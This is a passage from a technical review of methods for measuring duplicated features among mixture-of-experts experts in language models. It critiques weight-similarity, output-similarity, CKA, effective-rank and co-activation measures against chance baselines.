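Each $U_jV_j$ is a basis matrix of rank $k$ shared by all experts in the layer. The mixing weights $w_{ij}$ are positive and add up to 1 for each expert, $\Phi$ is a simple non-linear function, and $A_i$ is a matrix specific to expert $i$. Without using any text, the method adjusts all these parts to minimise the squared difference between $W_i$ and $\hat W_i$, separately for each layer and for each of the gate, up and down matrices.

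On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a rank of 226 shrank the whole model by 24%, and the average over nine benchmarks fell only from 84.9 to 84.3. At rank 147, the model was 36% smaller and averaged 82.4. Another method, MoLAE, which gives the experts a single shared matrix instead of a pool, averaged 76.0 at the same 24% reduction.

These results don't necessarily show that experts share much content, because much of each expert stays private. The private matrix $A_i$ alone has 37.5% as many parameters as the original. At rank 226, the shared pool adds another 37.2% per expert, and it contains 128 basis matrices for 128 experts. Each expert could therefore have its own basis, and the saving would then come from compressing each expert separately.

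Cao and colleagues find that experts draw on many bases at once, which they call "rich cross-expert sharing". However, the starting point of the optimisation encourages this. Before training, each expert gives its own basis a weight of 0.021 and each of the other 127 a weight of 0.0077, so 98% of the weight is on other experts' bases. Cao and colleagues chose this start because concentrating more weight on each expert's own basis made it harder for experts to learn to combine bases. Running the same procedure on random matrices, or on experts from unrelated models, would show how much of the mixing reflects content the experts really share.

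They plot the remaining weight error and quote comparisons between methods. On one layer's gate matrices, for example, the error was more than 20% lower than that of MoBE, an earlier method with fewer but full-rank bases. An experiment on another layer's gate matrices is more relevant to duplication. In it, they varied the number of bases while keeping the total storage fixed. The error was highest with 64 bases of rank 314, lowest with between 160 and 224 bases, and slightly higher again with 256 bases of rank 72. If the 128 experts had been 64 pairs of near-copies, 64 high-rank bases should have worked well. The result is some evidence against wholesale duplication in this layer, but many pairs could still partly overlap.

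Two experts can share a basis without sharing a feature. Each row of a gate matrix belongs to one neuron, and the method rebuilds it by using $A_i$ to combine rows made from the common pool. Two experts whose neurons all differ can use the same pool if those neurons respond to the same broad region of the space of hidden states. Like LorExperts and D²-MoE, the factorisation therefore measures shared variance, not the number of shared features.

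### Experts in different layers

All the comparisons so far are between experts in the same layer, so they would miss a feature stored by experts in two different layers. *SLEM* (Kim, Soro et al., 2026) compares experts from all layers. It trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and reconstructs it, on the expert weights of one model. Each neuron gets three codes, all unit vectors, for its gate row, up row and down column. The compatibility of two neurons is the average cosine similarity between their matching codes, and the similarity of two experts is the average compatibility over all pairs of neurons, one from each expert.

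That last average does not depend on neuron order, but it can be low even when experts share many neurons. Suppose two experts contain the same 1,000 neurons, and the codes of different neurons are at right angles. Only 1,000 of the million neuron pairs match, so the average similarity is 0.001 even though the experts are identical. This average equals the similarity of the experts' average codes, so it mostly reflects what all the neurons of an expert have in common, like the averaged gate rows that Lo and colleagues used. SLEM matches individual neurons only after choosing which experts to merge.

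Allowing experts to merge with partners from other layers had a small but mostly positive effect. Kim and colleagues merged pairs of experts in LFM2-8B-A1B, a model from Liquid AI, until a quarter of the experts were gone. Merging only within layers gave an average of 53.55 on three knowledge tests and 54.58 on four mathematics and coding tests, compared with 62.11 and 67.62 for the original model. Allowing pairs from different layers raised the averages to 54.82 and 56.74, though the score on MMLU, one of the knowledge tests, fell from 51.29 to 51.10. So a suitable partner is sometimes in another layer, at least by this method's measure of similarity. But merging across layers also changes which layers lose experts, and this could explain some of the gain without any duplication across layers.

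### Matching single neurons

A more direct approach is to split experts into neurons and check whether each neuron has a close match in another expert. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) do this in *Dropping Experts, Recombining Neurons*, with a compression method called DERN. DERN first drops the experts with the lowest average gate values on a calibration set and splits them into neurons. It then finds each neuron's closest match by cosine similarity among the neurons of the remaining experts, and moves the neuron to the matching expert if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Finally, it clusters the old and new neurons in each remaining expert and replaces each cluster with one averaged neuron, which brings the expert back to its original size.

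The share of neurons above the threshold is the closest thing in this research to a count of duplicates. Zhou and colleagues tested different thresholds on Mixtral 8x7B, keeping either four or six of the eight experts in each layer. In both cases, benchmark scores rose as the threshold increased from 0 to about 0.6, then dropped sharply. At the best setting, only a moderate fraction of the dropped neurons moved to a new expert.

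A cosine of 0.6 is far above chance. A Mixtral neuron's best match among the 57,344 neurons of four unrelated experts would have a cosine of about 0.05. The neurons that pass the threshold must therefore be related to neurons in other experts, though they are far from identical to them. If Mixtral's experts all began as copies of one dense network, as seems likely, these may be the neurons that have changed least since then.

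The improvement from moving neurons does not measure duplication. If a dropped neuron were an exact copy of one in the remaining expert, averaging the two would leave that expert unchanged. The benefit has to come from neurons that add something the remaining expert lacks, or from DERN's small adjustments to the router's scores. A layer of exact duplicates would gain almost nothing from recombination, although it would also lose little when the experts were dropped.

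The similarity score can also match neurons that behave differently and miss ones that are duplicates. The best-performing version of DERN compares only up rows and down columns and ignores the gate row, so two matched neurons may add the same vector to the output in response to different inputs. Including the gate row lowered DERN's average score slightly, from 70.8 to 70.2. A duplicate with reversed signs has a cosine of −1, so it never passes the threshold. Missing these duplicates matters less in Mixtral than in models trained from scratch, because a common origin would have given Mixtral's matching neurons the same signs.

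DeepSeekMoE 16B is one such model. In the layer that Zhou and colleagues plotted, its experts showed little similarity when compared neuron by neuron. They conclude that these experts are more independent than Mixtral's. Their score does not depend on neuron order, so it is better evidence than the near-zero scores for whole matrices. But it misses sign-reversed copies, and scattered overlap like that in the ten-expert example would barely affect a summary for each pair of experts.

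A proper count would need few changes to this procedure. It would compare each neuron with those in all the other experts, trying both signs and correcting for scale, then group the close matches and count the groups. In the ten-expert example, this would recover the figure of 5.5. Because it counts neurons, it would still miss a shared feature that one expert represents with a single neuron and another spreads over several.

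### Dictionaries of features

Dictionary methods try to find features that do not line up with single neurons. A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of directions and approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few of them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + c.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, and training keeps most entries of $z$ at 0. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a candidate feature, and the matching entry of $z$ is its strength. A crosscoder extends this to several sources of activations, with one shared $z$ and a separate $W_{\text{dec}}$ for each source.

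If a crosscoder were trained on the outputs of several experts, a dictionary entry with a long decoder column for two of them would be a candidate for a duplicated feature. The crosscoder needs both experts' outputs for the same tokens, so researchers would have to use tokens that the router sends to both, or run experts on tokens they would not normally receive. They would also have to check that each expert detects the feature itself rather than passing on information already in the hidden state. Nobody seems to have published a count of duplicated features obtained this way for the experts of a trained language model.

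The closest result comes from large sparse autoencoders, which developers sometimes split into smaller ones, called experts, with a router to choose between them. *Beyond Redundancy* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that the experts in such a system "frequently learn overlapping or identical features", and reports a design that reduces this redundancy by 99% and the reconstruction error by 24%. This result concerns features rather than shared variance, and it shows that routing alone does not stop experts from learning the same thing. But these experts learn to reconstruct a language model's activations, so how often they duplicate features is weak evidence about the experts inside the language model itself.

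Toy models make a direct count possible because researchers choose the features. Chaudhari and colleagues measured how much room each feature takes up in each expert. If $W_i^e$ is the weight vector of feature $i$ in expert $e$, and $\hat W_i^e$ is the same vector scaled to length 1, the feature's dimensionality is

$$D_i^e = \frac{\lVert W_i^e\rVert^2}{\sum_j\big(\hat W_i^e\cdot W_j^e\big)^2}.$$

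This value is 1 if the feature has a direction to itself, ½ if two equally long features share one direction, and 0 if the expert has not learned the feature. The values for all features and experts add up to roughly the total number of dimensions, so the experts use their full capacity. But the sum includes a feature once for every expert that stores it, so a layer of identical experts would give the same total. Chaudhari and colleagues plot the lengths of the vectors in each expert but do not count the features that occur in more than one expert.

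One of their experiments suggests why copies would be useful. They trained models with 100 features and ten experts, of which the router selected one per input. With an ordinary random start, 387 of 1,000 experts represented exactly one feature without overlap with others. The router chose such an expert 67% of the time when its feature was the only one present, but only 18% of the time when other features were present too. In the other 82% of cases, a different expert had to reconstruct the input, and it got that feature wrong unless it had its own version of it.

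Chaudhari and colleagues also describe an idealised model in which every expert represents its features cleanly, with one expert for each combination of features that can occur together. This design requires a lot of duplication, though they do not discuss it. With four features, two of them present at a time, there are six experts, one for each pair. Each feature appears in three experts, so the layer stores 12 features, of which only four are distinct. They caution that their toy results may not carry over to real models, and this design would be impossible at scale because 100 features with ten present at a time would need about 17 trillion experts.

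## Comparing what experts output for the same token

Shuffling an expert's neurons or reversing their signs in pairs changes its weights but not its output. Comparing outputs therefore avoids the main weakness of weight similarity, which can miss copies whose neurons are arranged differently. But output scores depend on which tokens the researcher uses and which property of the outputs the score measures.

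### Running every expert on the same hidden states

The router sends each token to only a few experts, so researchers have to override it to get outputs from all of them. Lo and colleagues first ran the text through the model normally and stored the hidden states leaving each layer. Then, for each layer separately, they fed in the stored states from the layer below and ran all the experts. Because every layer starts from stored states, running extra experts in one layer does not change the inputs to the next. This gives an output vector $E_i(x)$ for every expert $i$ and every token $x$.

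The model does not normally use most of these vectors, because the router would have sent the token to other experts. Training did not directly optimise the expert to handle such tokens well.

### The cosine for a single token

The simplest score is the cosine of the angle between two experts' outputs for one token:

$$\cos_{ij}(x)=\frac{E_i(x)\cdot E_j(x)}{\lVert E_i(x)\rVert\,\lVert E_j(x)\rVert}.$$

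Two random vectors of Mixtral's width, 4,096, typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.016 of zero, so a high similarity is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Lo and colleagues plotted this score for three tokens from the phrase "As an open source alternative to". In Mixtral 8x7B, similarity was fairly low in layers 22 to 27, but many pairs scored above 0.8 in the last two layers. The two experts selected for a token tended to produce more similar outputs than other pairs. In DeepSeekMoE, most scores were around zero, except in the last layer, where they were much higher. Grok-1's experts had similar outputs for all the plotted tokens, even though their weights are nearly unrelated.

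Two experts whose outputs for a token have a cosine similarity of 0.8 are still far from interchangeable. Replacing expert B's output with expert A's, rescaled to minimize the error, leaves a squared error of $1-0.8^2=36\%$ of the squared norm of B's output.

Without rescaling, the error can be larger, because the outputs can also differ in length, which the cosine does not measure. In Mixtral, the two selected experts usually had the longest outputs of the eight, so A's output would often be too short on tokens routed to B. In DeepSeekMoE, only the few experts with the longest outputs clearly tended to get high router scores, and in Grok-1, experts with longer outputs tended to get lower scores.

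A constant that all experts add to their outputs can also produce a high cosine. Suppose two experts output $m+r_1(x)$ and $m+r_2(x)$, where $m$ is the same for every token, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are equally long, unrelated to each other and at right angles to $m$. Their cosine is

$$\frac{\lVert m\rVert^2}{\lVert m\rVert^2+\lVert r\rVert^2}.$$

If $m$ is twice as long as the varying parts, the cosine is 0.8 even though the experts share no feature, since a feature has to depend on the input. Subtracting each expert's average output before computing the cosine would remove $m$, but Lo and colleagues compared the raw outputs.

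Lo and colleagues suggest that Grok-1's experts behave alike despite having different parameters because each is large enough to learn comprehensive knowledge. But a slight tendency shared by many neurons can also make the outputs of large experts similar. For a given token, about 8,290 of a Grok-1 expert's 32,768 neurons (25%) had an activation above 0.001. Suppose each of these neurons adds an equally long vector to the output, and 0.05% of each vector's squared length lies in one direction shared by the experts, always with the same sign. When an expert sums the vectors, the shared parts accumulate while the unrelated parts largely cancel. The shared part of the total is then about twice as long as the rest, so the outputs of two such experts have a cosine similarity of about 0.8.

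The corresponding down columns would have a cosine of at most 0.0005, too small for any of the weight comparisons to detect. Grok-1's experts could therefore have similar outputs and unrelated weights without storing the same features. They share a response to the input if the common direction changes from token to token, but only a constant if it stays the same. Centring the outputs would help to distinguish these cases.

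Mixtral's outputs also complicate the hypothesis that its experts are modified copies of Mistral 7B's feed-forward networks. The experts' weights are closer to those networks' weights than to one another's, but their outputs were closer to one another's than to those of the Mistral networks. Perhaps MoE training changed all the experts in a similar way. But if the Mistral networks received hidden states from Mistral rather than Mixtral, the different inputs could explain why their outputs were less similar to the experts'.

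### The average that cannot reach zero

For a longer test, Lo and colleagues used ten passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with about 1,100 tokens in all. They averaged the similarity of each pair over these tokens, using the angle instead of the cosine:

$$\text{angular similarity}=1-\frac{\arccos(\cos_{ij})}{\pi}.$$

This converts cosines of 1, 0.8, 0 and −1 to 1, 0.80, 0.5 and 0, respectively. Unrelated outputs should therefore average 0.5. But Lo and colleagues report that DeepSeekMoE's averages "approach zero", which would mean that its experts' outputs point in opposite directions.

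That is impossible for a whole layer, because two vectors that both point in the opposite direction to a third must point in the same direction. The angle between two vectors, divided by $\pi$, is the probability that a randomly oriented plane through the origin separates them. Such a plane splits the 64 outputs into two groups and separates at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 of the 2,016 pairs. The average angle divided by $\pi$ is therefore at most about 0.51, so the average angular similarity is at least about 0.49.

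So the reported values are probably ordinary cosines, or angular similarities on a different scale. Either would suggest that DeepSeekMoE's experts produce unrelated outputs on average, in line with the single-token results. This is good evidence against duplication of whole experts in most layers. Like weight scores, these values could miss a few shared neurons. They could also miss copies that respond only to rare tokens.

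### Distance between average outputs

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Retraining-Free Merging of Sparse MoE via Hierarchical Clustering*, use a cheaper comparison. Their method, HC-SMoE, averages each expert's outputs over $T$ tokens and measures the distance between the averages:

$$o_i=\frac1T\sum_x E_i(x),\qquad d_{ij}=\lVert o_i-o_j\rVert.$$

Chen and colleagues' method stores only one vector per expert, its average output. They computed these averages on 32 sequences of 2,048 tokens (about 65,500 tokens) from C4, a large collection of web text, then grouped experts with nearby averages for merging.

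The average squared gap between two experts' outputs, $\Delta_{ij}(x)$, shows what this distance leaves out. It splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\Delta_{ij}\rVert^2=\lVert o_i-o_j\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\lVert\Delta_{ij}-(o_i-o_j)\rVert^2.$$

The mean squared difference between two experts' outputs for the same token is the squared distance between their average outputs plus the amount the difference varies from token to token. If the averages are far apart, the experts therefore behave differently on the test text. They can also behave very differently when the averages are close, because the token-to-token variation can be any size.

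For example, suppose expert A outputs $m+s(x)u$ and expert B outputs $m-s(x)u$, where $m$ and $u$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1. If $s(x)$ is 3 for half the tokens and −3 for the other half, both experts have the average output $m$, so the distance between their averages is 0. But their outputs for each token have a cosine of −0.8. If later layers use $u$ to represent how formal the text is, the two experts push that representation in opposite directions for every token.

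Chen and colleagues support their method with a bound on the error from replacing each expert's output by its group's average output. For a token $x$, the squared error of the layer is at most

$$\sum_i P_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x)-\bar E_{g(i)}(x)\rVert^2,$$

where $P_i(x)$ is the gate value and $\bar E_{g(i)}(x)$ is the average output of expert $i$'s group for that token. This bound is sound, but it depends on differences at each token, which the averages $o_i$ do not preserve. In the example above, HC-SMoE would regard A and B as a perfect match, while the bound would correctly allow for a large error. The gate values in the bound also restrict it to tokens that an expert actually receives, whereas HC-SMoE averages over all tokens.

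### CKA: comparing how experts arrange tokens

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses the relations between tokens. For each expert, a researcher stacks the outputs for $N$ tokens as the rows of a matrix and subtracts the average row to get $\bar Z_i$. Linear CKA is then

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{ij}=\frac{\lVert\bar Z_i^{\top}\bar Z_j\rVert_F^2}{\lVert\bar Z_i^{\top}\bar Z_i\rVert_F\,\lVert\bar Z_j^{\top}\bar Z_j\rVert_F},$$

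where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. An equivalent procedure is to make a table for each expert with the dot product of its centred outputs for every pair of tokens, then compute the cosine between the two tables. The score is high if both experts give similar outputs to the same groups of tokens.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Diversifying the Expert Knowledge for Task-Agnostic Pruning in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, used CKA to compare the experts in Mixtral 8x7B, with the router disabled and 32 random samples from C4 as input. In the first layer, experts 2 to 5 consistently scored above 0.7 with one another. Zhang and colleagues concluded that removing one of these experts would probably have little effect on the model. Their printed formula lacks the square root in the denominator, possibly because of a misprint. Without the square root,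 identical experts would not generally score 1.

The score does not support their conclusion, because CKA does not change when all of one expert's outputs are rotated in the same way. CKA compares the dot products between each expert's outputs for different tokens, and rotation preserves these. If expert B's output is always expert A's output rotated by 90 degrees, their CKA is 1, but the cosine similarity between their outputs is 0 for every token, and B cannot replace A.

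Invariance to rotation is useful for comparing separate networks, because each network may use its own arbitrary coordinates. But experts in the same layer add their outputs to the same hidden state. If a direction in that state represents "French" to later layers, it does so whichever expert produced it, so rotating an expert's output changes its effect on the rest of the model.

The chance level of CKA is also high, for two reasons. The first is the number of tokens. With just two tokens, any two experts have a CKA of 1, provided each gives the tokens different outputs. For completely unrelated outputs spread evenly over $D$ dimensions, the expected score is about

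$$\frac{D}{N+D}.$$

At Mixtral's width of 4,096, the chance level of similarity is 0.99 for 32 output vectors and 0.06 for 65,536. It would therefore be much lower if Zhang and colleagues used every token in their 32 samples than if they used one vector per sample. Real outputs also concentrate in fewer directions, which lowers the chance level.

The second reason remains however many tokens the researcher uses. All experts receive the same hidden states, and even untrained networks tend to preserve some of the arrangement of their inputs. Suppose each expert simply multiplies the hidden state by its own random matrix. If the inputs effectively use $r$ directions, two such experts have an expected CKA of about

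$$\frac{D}{D+r}.$$

For random linear maps with Mixtral's dimensions, the score is 0.98 if the inputs use 100 directions, and it stays above 0.7 until they use about 1,750. Trained experts are not random linear maps, so these figures are only a rough baseline, but they show that two experts could easily score 0.7 without having learned anything in common. Untrained experts of the same size, scored on the same hidden states, would be a better baseline.

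CKA may be more informative for smaller components. *ACE* (Lee, Yun et al., 2026) used it to compare LoRA adapters, which are small trained corrections added to a model's weight matrices to adapt it to a new task. Each expert had its own adapters, and all of them received the same hidden states regardless of routing. By default, the comparison used 10,000 tokens and took place after 150 training steps. In the three OLMoE layers plotted, the adapters for the gate matrix formed groups with high CKA, while others remained distinct.

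An adapter passes its input through a narrow bottleneck, which lowers the CKA expected by chance. With a bottleneck of 16 dimensions and inputs that vary along 100 directions, the expected CKA of two random adapters is only about 0.14. High scores between adapters are therefore better evidence of similar learning than high scores between whole experts. But they compare the changes made in fine-tuning, not the knowledge already in the experts.

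CKA also suits the outputs of gate adapters better than those of whole experts. A gate adapter's output has one entry per neuron, and the order of an expert's neurons is arbitrary, so a comparison should not depend on it. But the order matters when exchanging adapters, because a shared adapter makes the same change to neuron 1 of every expert in its group, whether or not those neurons have the same function.

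### Five pairs that the scores misjudge

The table applies the three pairwise scores to constructed experts A and B. The last column gives the average squared gap between their outputs, divided by the average squared length of A's output. It is 0 for perfect copies and 1 when the error is as large as that from omitting A's output. The CKA figures apply when there are many more tokens than output dimensions.

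| Relation between A and B | Cosine | Distance between averages, in lengths of A's output | CKA | Relative squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same average, opposite responses ($s=\pm3$, as above) | −0.8 | 0 | 1 | 3.6 |
| Same constant, unrelated varying parts half as long | 0.8 | 0 | about 0 | 0.4 |
| B's output is A's turned by 90 degrees, averages are zero | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B's output is three times A's, averages are zero | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
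| Same varying part, perpendicular constants of equal length | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In every row, at least one score indicates a perfect match, yet replacing A with B would cause a considerable error. The last pair is an excellent candidate for merging because the two experts' outputs differ by the same vector for every token, but HC-SMoE's distance would count against merging them.

The relative squared gap comes closest to measuring how well one expert could replace another, and it uses the same outputs as the cosine. It does not measure how many features two experts share, because the gap can be large even if half their neurons are identical.

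### Counting directions across a whole layer

Wang and colleagues look at all experts in a layer together. Their effective ranks come from a matrix of the $N$ experts' average outputs and its singular values $\sigma_1\geq\sigma_2\geq\dots$. The square of each singular value is the part of the averages' total squared length that lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions. With $p_j=\sigma_j^2/\sum_k\sigma_k^2$ as the share of direction $j$, they compute two versions of effective rank:

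$$r_{\text{entropy}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j\log p_j\Big),\qquad r_{\text{stable}}=\frac{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

The stable rank and the entropy rank both equal $N$ when the averages are spread evenly over $N$ directions, and 1 when they all lie along one line. The stable rank depends only on the largest direction's share of the total, while the entropy rank uses the shares of all directions.

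Their third measure estimates how many different kinds of output distribution the layer contains, which they call modes. It describes each expert by the average $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of every output coordinate (here $\sigma_i$ is a vector, not a singular value), and computes

$$d_{ij}=\lVert\mu_i-\mu_j\rVert^2+\lVert\sigma_i-\sigma_j\rVert^2,\qquad K_{ij}=\exp\Big(-\frac{d_{ij}}{c\,\tau}\Big),$$

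where $\tau$ is the median distance in the layer and $c$ is 0.5. The number of modes is $(\sum_j\lambda_j)^2/\sum_j\lambda_j^2$, where the $\lambda_j$ are the eigenvalues of $K$. Since every expert has a similarity of 1 with itself, this equals $N^2/\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2$.

None of the three measures exceeded 63–65% of the number of experts in any layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite (64 experts) or Qwen3-30B-A3B (128 experts). Wang and colleagues call this "substantial structured redundancy". Whether the result shows redundancy depends on how high the measures would be for experts with nothing in common.

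Random independent vectors have a stable rank of about

$$\frac{N}{\big(1+\sqrt{N/d}\,\big)^2},$$

where $d$ is the width of the hidden state, 2,048 in both models. Their entropy rank is much higher, roughly $N e^{-N/(2d)}$. The table gives these chance levels together with two reference values for the number of modes, all as a share of the number of experts.

| Reference value | 64 experts | 128 experts |
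|---|---|---|
| Stable rank of random vectors | 72% | 64% |
| Entropy rank of random vectors | 98% | 97% |
| Modes if all experts are equally far apart | 46% | 30% |
| Highest possible number of modes | 63% | 46% |

The number of modes is low by construction. Because $\tau$ is the median distance, at least half of all pairs are within $\tau$ of each other. With $c=0.5$, each of these pairs has a similarity of at least $e^{-2}$, or 0.135, whatever the experts output. Even if all other pairs had a similarity of zero, 64 experts could form at most about 41 modes, and 128 experts at most about 59.

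Wang and colleagues tested five values of $c$ between 0.35 and 2 and took the low counts at every value as a sign that the result is robust. But increasing $c$ also lowers the maximum possible count. At $c=2$, a layer of 64 experts cannot have more than about five modes. The measure could still be useful for comparing layers with the same number of experts, but a value below $N$ is not evidence of redundancy.

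Another weakness of the distance $d_{ij}$ is that it compares the overall distributions of two experts' outputs without matching them token by token. The opposite experts in the first row of the earlier table have the same averages and standard deviations, so $d_{ij}$ would not distinguish them.

A stable rank of 64% would be at the chance level for Qwen3-30B-A3B and only slightly below it for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A much lower value would not be decisive either, because even small common components lower the stable rank sharply. For 64 vectors of equal length, it is 64 if they are orthogonal but about 15 if every pair has a cosine of 0.05.

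The highest entropy rank, 65%, is far below the 97–98% expected from random vectors, so the experts' average outputs are clearly not independent vectors of equal length. The rank could be this low without groups of experts doing the same work. If every pair of average outputs had a cosine of about 0.2 and nothing else in common, the entropy rank would also be around 65%. A constant that every expert adds would have this effect, and Wang and colleagues do not subtract the layer's common average before computing the ranks. Averages of unequal length would also lower the entropy rank.

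Like HC-SMoE's distance, both ranks use only average outputs, so they can also miss duplication. If all experts computed the same function of the token but each added a different constant, their average outputs could point in $N$ different directions and give nearly full rank.

### How the choice of tokens changes the score

Averages over all tokens can hide large differences on the few tokens that matter for a particular expert. Suppose expert B receives 5% of tokens. On those tokens, the squared gap between A and B is twice B's squared output, while on the other 95% it is only 0.1 times that amount. The average over all tokens is

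$$0.95\times0.1+0.05\times2=0.195,$$

if B's outputs are equally long throughout. A therefore seems to match about 80% of B's output, although on B's own tokens A would be worse than no expert at all.

To test whether A can stand in for B, a researcher should measure the gap on the tokens that the router sends to B, weighted by B's gate value:

$$R_{A\to B}=\frac{\sum_{x\in X_B} g_B(x)^2\,\lVert E_A(x)-E_B(x)\rVert^2}{\sum_{x\in X_B} g_B(x)^2\,\lVert E_B(x)\rVert^2}.$$

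Here $X_B$ is the set of tokens routed to B. $R_{A\to B}$ usually differs from $R_{B\to A}$, which uses A's tokens, whereas the scores above are all symmetric.

Running experts on every token and averaging the similarity of their outputs can also understate how much two experts duplicate each other in practice if they agree on the tokens they both receive but not on others. Lo and colleagues found that selected experts in Mixtral tended to give more similar outputs than unselected ones.

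The subject of the text seems to matter less to the broad patterns. Lo and colleagues repeated their comparison on about 266,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, 84,000 of school mathematics and 188,000 of programming material. The average similarities in Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE followed the same patterns as before. They did not repeat the comparison for Grok-1, so the evidence for its high similarity on single tokens still comes from one short phrase.

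Even when the pattern across a whole layer stays similar, different experts may come out as near-duplicates each time. Chen and colleagues also computed average outputs on mathematics and code instead of C4. This change of data shifted the merged model's average score over eight benchmarks by up to 2.4 percentage points, and its score on a single benchmark by up to 8.7. They conclude that the grouping is stable, but different groupings can produce similar average scores, so comparing the groups themselves would be a more direct test.

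When Zhang and colleagues collect outputs for pruning, they randomly mix token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input) to avoid fitting the groups too closely to a small sample. But these mixtures may produce hidden states that no actual text would, and agreement between experts on such states is not evidence that they duplicate a feature the model uses.

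## Comparing which tokens experts serve

Researchers can record which tokens the router sends to each expert, rather than override the router to compare outputs. If two experts receive the same kinds of tokens, they may have learned the same features. An ordinary pass through the model already produces this data, so collecting it takes little extra compute. But the evidence is indirect, because none of the measures below uses what the experts compute.

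### Similarity of router scores

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Merge, Then Compress*, use router scores to choose which experts to merge. Their method, M-SMoE, takes each expert's raw score $h_i(x)=r_i\cdot x$, where $r_i$ is the router's vector for expert $i$, before the softmax. The similarity of two experts is the cosine between their scores over a batch of tokens:

$$\mathrm{sim}_{ij}=\frac{\sum_x h_i(x)\,h_j(x)}{\sqrt{\sum_x h_i(x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_x h_j(x)^2}}.$$

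Li and colleagues give two reasons for using the router to compare experts. First, experts with similar router vectors tend to receive similar tokens, so training changes them in similar ways. Second, experts that are already similar should get similar router scores on most tokens. Li and colleagues also tried comparing the router vectors directly, but comparing the scores worked better for merging.

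The formula does not use the experts' weights, so replacing expert $j$'s weights with random numbers while keeping its router vector would not change the similarity in that layer.

Adding the same number to every expert's raw score for a token can also change the cosine, even though it leaves the softmax unchanged and the router selects the same experts with the same gate values. For example, if two experts have unrelated scores with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, their cosine is 0, but adding 3 to all scores raises it to 0.9. Subtracting each token's average score over all experts would remove this effect.

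Every token counts equally, including those that neither expert receives. In a layer that selects 8 of 128 experts, about 88% of tokens go to neither of two unrelated experts with average loads. A high similarity may therefore mostly reflect tokens that neither expert receives.

### How often two experts run together

Co-activation counts only the router's final choices. *OLMoE* (2024), the technical report on the model of that name, defines it as

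$$\mathrm{coact}(i,j)=\frac{n_{ij}}{n_i},$$

where $n_i$ is the number of tokens for which the router selects expert $i$, and $n_{ij}$ is the number for which it selects both. The measure is not symmetric. If expert $j$ runs on 60% of all tokens, it will run on about 60% of any unrelated expert's tokens too, so a high value may only mean that $j$ is popular.

The OLMoE developers measured co-activation on a sample of web text from C4 and found few pairs of experts within a layer that often activate together. They suggest that such pairs could perhaps be merged, and that their scarcity may indicate little redundancy. *FLAME-MoE* (2025) applies the same measure to another open model and draws the same conclusion from mostly low scores, although the highest score rose from 0.38 in layer 2 to 0.70 in layer 18.

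Most scores have to be low, however, whatever the experts have learned. If the router selects $k$ of $N$ experts, each selected expert has exactly $k-1$ companions. Its average co-activation with the other experts is therefore always

$$\frac{k-1}{N-1}.$$

OLMoE's router picks 8 of 64 experts for each token, so an expert's average co-activation with the others is 7/63, or 11%, and no expert can have a co-activation above 50% with more than 13 others. Low co-activation is not evidence against duplication, because every pair would score about 11% even if all 64 experts were identical and the router picked 8 at random.

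Only pairs far above the average are informative. In layer 7 of OLMoE, experts 23 and 48 had a co-activation of 60%, and popularity is unlikely to explain it because the load on C4 was fairly even. Both experts respond to connecting words and punctuation, but they rank first for different ones. Expert 23 had the highest router score for 55% of occurrences of "Therefore" and 46% of "So", and expert 48 for 41% of "Then" and 42% of "compared". Both might store a feature for connecting words, or each might do a different part of the processing.

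### A fall in co-activation after fine-tuning

In *Exploiting Mixture-of-Experts Redundancy Unlocks Multi-modal Generative Abilities*, Dutt, Hanspal and colleagues (2025) treat co-activation as a measure of redundancy. They started from LLaMA-MoE, a text model that selects 4 of 16 experts, and trained it on 7.5 million samples to generate images. Their graph shows that average co-activation fell, most in the early layers. They conclude that the model used its redundant experts to learn the new task.

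But with 4 of 16 experts selected, the average over all pairs is 3/15, or 20%, both before and after training, as long as every expert runs at least once. Either some experts were unused or Dutt and colleagues averaged differently.

Unused experts could produce such a fall. If the router used only 12 of a layer's 16 experts before fine-tuning, and the average includes only those 12, the average would be 3/11, or 27%, and would fall to 20% once all 16 were in use. This would fit the paper's finding that image tokens in the first layer went mainly to experts that text tokens rarely selected. It would mean that the model had spare capacity, which is different from storing the same features twice.

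LLaMA-MoE is an odd model in which to look for duplicate experts. Its developers made the experts by randomly dividing the neurons of each feed-forward network in a dense model, with no neuron in more than one expert. Before the split, all of these neurons processed every token, so high co-activation between experts could easily mean that they complement each other rather than duplicate each other.

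### Usage profiles

A usage profile describes the kinds of tokens that an expert serves. If $u_{ic}$ is the share of expert $i$'s selections that fall in category $c$, the cosine between the lists of shares $u_i$ and $u_j$ measures how similar the profiles of experts $i$ and $j$ are. Unlike co-activation, this measure can detect experts that serve the same kind of text but never the same token.

Tsao, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Is MoE Routing a Huffman Code?*, compared the 256 experts in each layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B by where they were selected in 782 correct solutions to mathematics problems. They gave each expert a profile of 14 numbers. Four are its shares of selections in steps that set up the problem, add or subtract, multiply or divide, or do something else. The other ten are its shares in each tenth of the solution. Tsao and colleagues scaled the two parts separately to give them equal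 influence.

| Cosine between profiles | Lowest layer | Average layer | Highest layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over pairs | 0.886 | 0.908 | 0.949 |
| 90th percentile | 0.983 | 0.987 | 0.993 |
| 99th percentile | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.998 |

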